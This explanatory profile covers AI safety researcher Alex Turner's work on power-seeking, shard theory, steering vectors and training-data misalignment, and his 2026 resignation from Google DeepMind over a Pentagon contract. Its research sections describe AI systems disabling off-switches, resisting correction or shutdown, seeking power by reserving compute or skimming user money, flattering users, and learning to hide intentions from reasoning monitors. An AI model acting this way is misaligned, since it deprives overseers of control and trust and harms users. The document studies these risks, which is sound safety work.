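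Turner began by studying AI side effects. Telling an AI everything people want when they ask it to clean a room is hard, but penalising drastic actions, such as making a mess, seemed easier. This requires defining "drastic". Earlier researchers had measured how much an action changes the world. Turner objected that a bomb in an empty desert changes the world but matters to nobody, so he measured changes in what an agent can achieve.

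His method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of randomly generated goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. Disabling its own off-switch would help the AI reach almost any goal, so the penalty discourages this. The method worked in tiny grid worlds. In 2020 it also worked in a larger game, where the AI destroyed red dots for reward and left fragile green patterns alone, though it earned no reward for protecting them.

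Turner is still fond of this work but now finds its proposed uses "quaint". He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and simulated games, but it came from language. A robot with a language model would probably understand that its owner wants the vases intact, and would break them only by accident. He thinks the penalty might one day make AI agents check with people before taking major actions, but admits that just asking the agents to check may be enough. These points answer the worry that an agent will misunderstand a request, but a penalty could still be useful for one that understands it and does something drastic anyway.

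Turner's next subject was power, which he defined as an agent's average ability to get a high reward across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less as γ gets smaller. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front turns the remaining sum into an average per step.

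*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Smith and colleagues, proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, an agent might have to end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. For any reward function that scores "off" highest, swapping that score with each of the others in turn gives three reward functions under which staying on is best. Counted this way, shutdown is the best choice for only a quarter of reward functions.

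Turner (2022) concluded from results like this in his PhD thesis that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The weak point is the step from counting reward functions to predicting what a trained system will do. The follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents choose optimally and found the same tendency in many other kinds of decision-making. But Turner now says the papers treat reward as the agent's goal, which he has argued against since 2022. He is proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, yet sometimes fantasises about retracting the 2021 paper so that it stops misleading people. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems don't establish the kind of power-seeking that could lead to human extinction or disempowerment.

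Turner developed shard theory with Quintin Pope in 2022. They proposed that people and AI systems have many small values, or "shards", that become active in particular situations, instead of one fixed goal. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a shard that favours friendship when friends are around. If AI values form this way, a system might not need perfect values to be safe, because a strong enough set of good shards would still influence its decisions.

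Turner still thinks shard theory is broadly correct. His regrets are mostly about presentation. He and Pope underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions, and he wishes he had set out his claims as separate propositions, which are easier to criticise. He would now call it a "frame" instead of a theory. He says it suits chatbots less well than agents because it is harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be.

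At the end of 2022, Turner switched from theory to experiments. AI was advancing quickly, he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that arguing online achieves little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people couldn't do and wait for them to ask how. So he had begun to withdraw from the forum's debates almost two years before he moved his posts.

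The experiments began with a network trained to find cheese in a maze. Turner's team found that setting one of its internal values to +5.5 often made it go to a location they chose. He considers the team's results strong evidence that AI systems learn a mix of goals, though a maze-solving network is very different from a language model.

Turner then moved on to steering vectors. To make one, a researcher records a language model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second from the first. Adding the difference to the model's activity as it writes makes its text more positive. In the proudest retrospective on the research page, written in October 2024, Turner recalls giving the technique a 60% chance of becoming a big deal for language models after seeing it work on only a few mazes. Three months later, he recorded on his mistakes page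 that steering had failed to beat ordinary prompts on Gemini. The research page mentions this failure in one sentence, above the retrospective.

### Research since the launch

Two of the launch articles were about AI. In "Intrinsic power-seeking", Turner argued that an AI might come to want power for its own sake. Many tasks involve gaining power, such as money or computing time. If training keeps strengthening the steps that gain it, the AI may learn to take those steps even when the task doesn't require them. It might reserve extra computing time "just in case", or skim a little of the user's money. Turner compared this to flattery, which he thinks models learn because people reward answers they like. The problem is hard to correct with ordinary feedback, because an AI that wants power for itself and one that wants it for the task may act in the same way. He therefore hoped to base feedback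 on the model's internal activity.

On LessWrong, one reader saw no difference between the idea in *Intrinsic power-seeking* and the familiar worry that an AI would seek power as a means to other ends. The reader argued that any useful agent would keep some spare computing time as insurance. The reader also thought that Turner's two predictions had already come true and that the older theory explained them just as well. Turner was not in the thread, but another user sent him part of the objection and posted a paraphrase of his answer, which was that the AI would seek power directly, without any larger plan that called for it. The first reader did not understand the answer and dropped the subject.

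The other article is about how language models process text. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total. Turner and others had found that this total grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2-XL, an older model from OpenAI. If it grows by 5% per layer, a total of size 100 reaches about 432 after 30 layers, and an early output of size 5 goes from 5% of the total to about 1%. Turner asked whether later layers can still use an output that makes up so little of the total.

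Joseph Miller tested this by letting each of the model's 48 layers receive the outputs of only a limited number of layers before it. The model's prediction error was almost 9 under the tightest limit and fell most steeply as the limit rose from 10 to 25 layers. It then approached its normal value of about 3.1. This suggests that distant layers matter less, but Turner pointed out that a limit of 25 changes nothing for roughly the first half of the layers, since they have no more than 25 layers before them.

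*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, published in March 2025, has probably led to more work by other people than any other article on the site. In it, Turner warned that training models on text predicting that AI will have bad goals could help give them bad goals. He asked researchers to build a dataset for measuring the effect and to compare remedies on small models. He then wanted an AI company to try the best remedies at scale. The LessWrong version is only a link, but it drew 29 comments. Turner wrote at least five of them, four months after saying he would stay out of the comments.

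AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* disputes the idea that text about misaligned AI can make models trained on it misaligned. It argues that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, despite the fictional robots in its training text, and that its odd habits tend to come from what later training rewarded. Turner himself called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

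Researchers have since tested it by training small models (6.9 billion parameters) on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. So Turner seems to have been right that the mechanism exists, and the AI Futures Project may still be right that other parts of training matter more.

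Turner did much of his other recent research with colleagues at Google DeepMind or with junior researchers he supervised through the mentoring programme MATS. The DeepMind team worked on "consistency training", which teaches a model to ignore irrelevant hints. If someone asks what 2+2 is and adds that a maths expert usually picks 5, the model learns to respond as it would have without the hint. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less prone to flattery and harder to trick into breaking its rules. Because the model supplies its own target answers, the training data doesn't go out of date, but the training can't correct an answer that was already wrong without the hint.

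One of his MATS teams studied how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The usual methods only suppress it, and a little retraining brings it back. The team found that training a fresh network to imitate the suppressed model made the knowledge much harder to restore. Another team studied the written reasoning that models produce before answering, which people read to catch bad intentions. Developers often avoid penalising this reasoning in case models learn to hide their intentions. The team showed that penalising only the final answers can have the same effect, since a model that learns to make its answers look safe may also make its reasoning look safe. Their remedies helped in two of the three settings they tried.

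### The resignation essay

Turner published *Why I left Google DeepMind* on July 15, 2026, with an estimated reading time of 54 minutes. His campaign inside Google began in January, after federal agents shot and killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to immigration authorities. It soon widened to military AI. The Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Turner expected Google to give in to similar pressure. In late April the press reported that Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon. The contract allowed the AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose" and required Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. It included a statement that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without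 appropriate human oversight. But Turner considered this wording non-binding, and Google had no right to veto the government's decisions.

Turner had offered an alternative, a 25-page proposal written during his vacation days, and has since published a general version on his site. The proposal would require human control whenever a weapon selects and attacks a target, and would forbid using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who aren't already under investigation. Seven senior employees would review contracts and report to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. They could only advise, but a yearly internal report would disclose when management had overruled them. Turner suggested over lunch that Dean lead the group, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner then messaged Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal.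 As far as Turner knows, they never did. Turner had deliberately made the plan depend on the chief scientist, which now looks like a weakness because Dean left the company that summer.

Turner had already thought about leaving, and says he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed. Once it did, he could no longer make himself work. He blames senior people who had pledged never to support autonomous weapons. He guesses that Dean never threatened to quit, since such a threat should have produced at least one binding term. The absence of one is weak evidence, because Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, so Dean could have made the threat and still won nothing. Turner also acknowledges that his accounts of private conversations are hard to check. He described them only briefly and left out words he had no permission to quote.

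Google does not seem to have replied to the essay publicly, but its management had already defended the contract, calling providing access to commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Turner answered that such access normally lets a company check how customers use its models, but he guesses that the military runs Gemini on isolated servers, which would prevent such checks. If so, there may also be nobody trained to read the model's reasoning for signs of deception, which he considers a risk to humanity in its own right. Hassabis told an interviewer that the company's principles hadn't changed and that the benefits of any project must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replied that a principle is a commitment made beforehand, and that Hassabis had co-written the 2025 announcement of revised principles that no longer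 ruled out weapons.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's, and that Anthropic was the only AI lab to refuse. Turner thinks a refusal by Google could have encouraged others to hold out.

### How the essay reached readers

Turner sent subscribers to his Substack newsletter a link to the essay and the text of his Twitter thread about it. He also posted the essay on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Transformer, a publication about AI, ran his version titled *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* for readers who might never visit a forum or a researcher's personal site. The second part of *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a newsletter article that also appeared on LessWrong, was about the resignation. Its "cautionary tale" was that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to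 Google on condition that something like the Pentagon deal would not happen, and it had happened anyway.

News outlets reported the story within days. In India, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that around 600 Google employees had opposed the agreement. The headline of Sina's *原则都是骗人的！DeepMind科学家辞职曝光内幕* (2026) begins "Principles are all lies!" and goes on to say that Google wants to build AI weapons, which is more than Turner alleged. *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, summarizes the contract as having no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner's Twitter thread gives the same impression, and readers have to open the essay to learn about the non-binding sentence.

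More people left Google DeepMind in the autumn. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) covered the departure of the research engineer Sofia Liguori. She objected to the company's current military contracts rather than to speculative dangers from future AI. Turner had objected to the Pentagon deal on both grounds.
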